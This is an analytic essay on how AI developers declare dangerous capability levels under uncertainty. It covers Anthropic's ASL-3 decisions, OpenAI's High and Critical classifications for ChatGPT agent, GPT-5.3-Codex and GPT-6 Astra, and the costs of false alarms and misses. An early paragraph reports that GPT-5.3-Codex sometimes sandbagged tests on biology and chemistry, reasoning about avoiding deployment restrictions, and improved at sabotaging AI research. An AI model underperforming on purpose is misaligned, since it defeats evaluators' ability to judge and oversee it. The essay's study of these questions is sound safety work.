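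OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a similar problem caused by a change in the product. While SecureBio was testing the agent on biology questions, the agent apparently stopped working through long chains of searches and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on those questions fell below those of o3, an older model.

A model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, the model mentioned avoiding deployment restrictions in its reasoning. Apollo also found that it was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, and noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to cause harm.

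As a precaution, OpenAI counts a refusal as a success when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. On one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave only a safe partial answer 30% of the time, so the rule can raise a score considerably. It makes testers less likely to miss a capability, but more likely to report one the model doesn't have. The rule doesn't help when a model deliberately gives a wrong answer, because testers can't easily distinguish that from ignorance.

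Developers sometimes extend an inability argument to models they haven't built yet by assuming that weaker warning signs will appear before the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart object that a better elicitation method could make both appear at once. The developer would then have no warning.

### The biological declarations of 2025

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its name at the time for the set of safeguards above its baseline. The threshold for these safeguards was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons such as a pandemic virus. In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with only the internet scored 25% on average, and the group that also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%.

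Anthropic tested the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in the same way and released it with baseline protection. The table shows where both models fell on three of the tests:

| Test | Low-concern range | High-concern range | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the planning trial | 2.8 times or less | 5 times or more | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Virology task 1 | below 50% | above 80% | 55% | 83% |
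| Virology task 2 | below 50% | above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |

Anthropic did not decide either case on the numbers alone. Opus 4 stayed within the low-concern range in the planning trial, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the capability. Anthropic did rule it out for Sonnet 4, even though that model was above the low-concern range on both virology tasks, partly because experts who probed both models found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker.

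The planning trial was also too small to be precise. Anthropic reports a margin of 13 points on each of the two averages. If the margins describe uncertainty about those averages, the improvement could be anywhere from 1.3 times (50% against 38%) to 6.3 times (76% against 12%), a range that runs from little concern to serious concern.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites the model's clearly better results on some weapons-related tasks, and does not give weak elicitation as the main reason for the decision. It adds that tests for dangerous capabilities are inherently difficult, and that a model's status takes longer to determine as it gets closer to a threshold. The decision also predated some of this evidence. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to protect its next most advanced model even if it hadn't determined that the protection was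 necessary, because it wanted to be ready and to start improving the safeguards.

Those safeguards included classifiers that monitored the model's inputs and outputs and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report ways around the classifiers and used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One control limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights, so that stealing them would take longer.

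OpenAI made a similar decision two months later for ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and run code. It treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its main reason was that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and a series of minor improvements could carry a model across it.

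The test results were mixed. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. The agent did no better than earlier models at virology troubleshooting. Outside experts thought it could greatly help people who had laboratory experience, but it also gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

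OpenAI warned that longer runs, more fine-tuning or other scaffolds could reveal more capability than its tests had, but it cited the accumulated gains as the reason for its decision. The agent's safeguards included refusals and systems that flagged suspicious requests for expert review, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI used almost the same wording in the GPT-5 system card to place that model at the same level.

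Later evidence has not clearly confirmed either decision. The laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant benefit from models of that period, while the study of written protocols found a large benefit for non-experts. In a later post, Anthropic still described ASL-3 as a precautionary decision. Later models have come closer to the threshold or crossed it. This suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI were right to prepare, but it doesn't show that their 2025 models had already reached the threshold.

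### From High to Critical in hacking

In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below its High level in cybersecurity but expected a model to reach that level soon. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed all three canary thresholds, so OpenAI could no longer argue, as it had for earlier models, that the model lacked the capability.

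The largest change was in attacks on simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex in eight. On the web application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. With 34 challenges and three runs of each, that gap is about three runs out of 102. OpenAI had earlier cleared GPT-5.2-Codex because it lacked the required consistency, so if that judgement depended mainly on this test, a few lucky runs could have changed it.

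The results of an outside test were less alarming. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the realistic multi-stage scenarios and seemed broadly similar to its predecessors. Irregular described the High designation as a "conservative deployment posture". But Irregular ran the new model in OpenAI's coding scaffold and the older ones in its own, so the comparison partly reflects the scaffolds. The new model also sometimes gave up or asked for hints, and the testers had to restart it.

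OpenAI's stated reasons were that the model had passed its tests and that those tests had limits. It did not cite a particular weakness in elicitation. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and monitored accounts for suspicious activity. It also sent some high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model, according to *Cyber Safety*. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI extended the approach to a general-purpose model a month later.

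GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case in which a developer first could not rule out a capability and later concluded that the model had it. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on new internal results and expert assessments. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI said it believed Astra met the threshold. It released the model two days later.

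ThaiCERT (2026), Thailand's computer emergency response team, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning vulnerabilities into working attacks. This score supports the Critical classification but doesn't establish it on its own, because a Critical model must also find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. OpenAI made both assessments, so the second did not independently confirm the first. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same classification in November.

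Uncertainty about Astra's capabilities was enough for OpenAI to slow its work. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. OpenAI also planned to give the advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers first. In tests with prompts designed to get past the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

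### One threshold accepted and the next rejected

A model's failure on tests never proves that it lacks a capability, so developers who took "cannot rule out" literally would have to apply it to every threshold. In practice, they treat doubt as a reason for safeguards at one level but not at the next.

Anthropic could not rule out the ASL-3 threshold for Claude Opus 4 but did rule out ASL-4, which concerned help for much more capable groups, such as state weapons programmes. On four of six computational biology tasks, the model scored clearly below the rule-out mark. On another, half the outputs from Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored above it. Anthropic noted that models could get high scores on some of these tasks by finding or remembering published answers, and concluded that Opus 4 was still far from the ASL-4 threshold. That conclusion may well have been right, but it depended on a judgement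 about which high scores to discount. Anthropic also described its work on the ASL-4 threat as preliminary.

The decision on Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026 had the same form. Anthropic kept the safeguards for CB-1 (known chemical and biological weapons) but concluded that the model did not reach CB-2 (new ones) because it still had several of an earlier model's weaknesses. This is an inability argument, so it depends on whether better elicitation could have overcome those weaknesses.

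The evidence for the lower threshold had grown since 2025. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed CB-1. It also says that Anthropic's 2026 policy puts less emphasis on a yes-or-no answer for each threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. This suits evidence that is rarely decisive, but it gives outsiders fewer fixed criteria for checking a decision.

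### The cost of each kind of error

A false alarm puts expensive safeguards on a model that doesn't need them, while a miss leaves a dangerous model with too little protection. If *q* is the chance that the model has the capability, *H* is the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* is the cost of the safeguards, then the safeguards are worth having when:

**q × H > C, or equivalently q > C / H**

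Suppose the safeguards cost $20 million. If they would prevent $1 billion of harm, they are worthwhile when the chance that the model has the capability is above 2%. If they would prevent $100 million, the chance has to be above 20%. A model with an 8% chance should get the safeguards in the first case but not in the second. A pandemic would do so much harm that even a small chance can justify expensive safeguards, which is the best argument for acting before the capability is confirmed. But nobody can estimate the harm precisely, so the developer's assumption about it can matter more than the test result.

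False alarms mostly burden users. Suppose users seek help with a weapon in one of every 100,000 conversations, and a classifier blocks 95% of those conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 100 million conversations, it would block 950 harmful ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, so roughly 99% of the blocked conversations would be harmless. Anthropic accepts that false positives are inevitable but expects them to affect only a narrow range of use. It exempts some vetted organisations, and reports that the classifiers require a moderate amount of extra computing.

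In cybersecurity, the same request may come from an attacker or from someone testing their own system, so *C* also includes attacks that defenders fail to prevent because they couldn't use the model. OpenAI gives trusted defenders more access for this reason. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards can also interrupt work unrelated to security, and that a flagged task stops completely if the customer is using the model through OpenAI's API.

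A developer can correct a false alarm more easily than a miss. Anthropic kept the option of removing ASL-3 protections if it later found that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. In the meantime, it could learn how the safeguards worked in practice, which would help with the next model even if this one hadn't needed them. After a miss, the developer can add safeguards, but it can't take back help the model has already given an attacker.

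### Less information and more judgement

A declaration based on doubt gives readers less information about the model, because "High" can mean either that the model clearly has the capability or that a cautious developer couldn't rule it out. Readers can easily miss the difference. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes OpenAI as classifying ChatGPT agent as "having" High capability, although it later explains that the step was precautionary. If a developer gives every new model the same label, the label also no longer shows how much more dangerous one model is than another.

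The approach can reduce a developer's incentive to find out more. Once the developer has added the safeguards, an expensive human trial is unlikely to change what it does next, so it may not run one. Ho and Berg, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion about Claude Opus 4 and whether existing biological tests provide strong evidence about real risk. Anthropic had published many of its results but withheld some thresholds and scores as too sensitive, sharing them only with its outside testing partners.

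When a threshold depends on the best score found, a developer that searches harder is more likely to cross it and have to add safeguards. A strict "cannot rule out" standard could correct this by requiring safeguards unless the developer can rule the capability out, which a superficial search cannot do. This works only if someone other than the developer can reject a weak search, because a developer that judges its own evidence can still decide that brief testing was enough.

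Outsiders also need to know what follows from the declaration. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical commentary on that release, objects that OpenAI didn't say whether it had put its High security controls in place, and that the standard was too vague for outsiders to check such a claim.

A developer could make these decisions easier to check by publishing its estimates of the chance that the model has the capability and the chance that its testers would have found the capability if it existed. It could also set a date for the test and state which result would lead it to remove the safeguards. The developer would then have to end a provisional classification with either a finding or an explanation of why it still doesn't have one.
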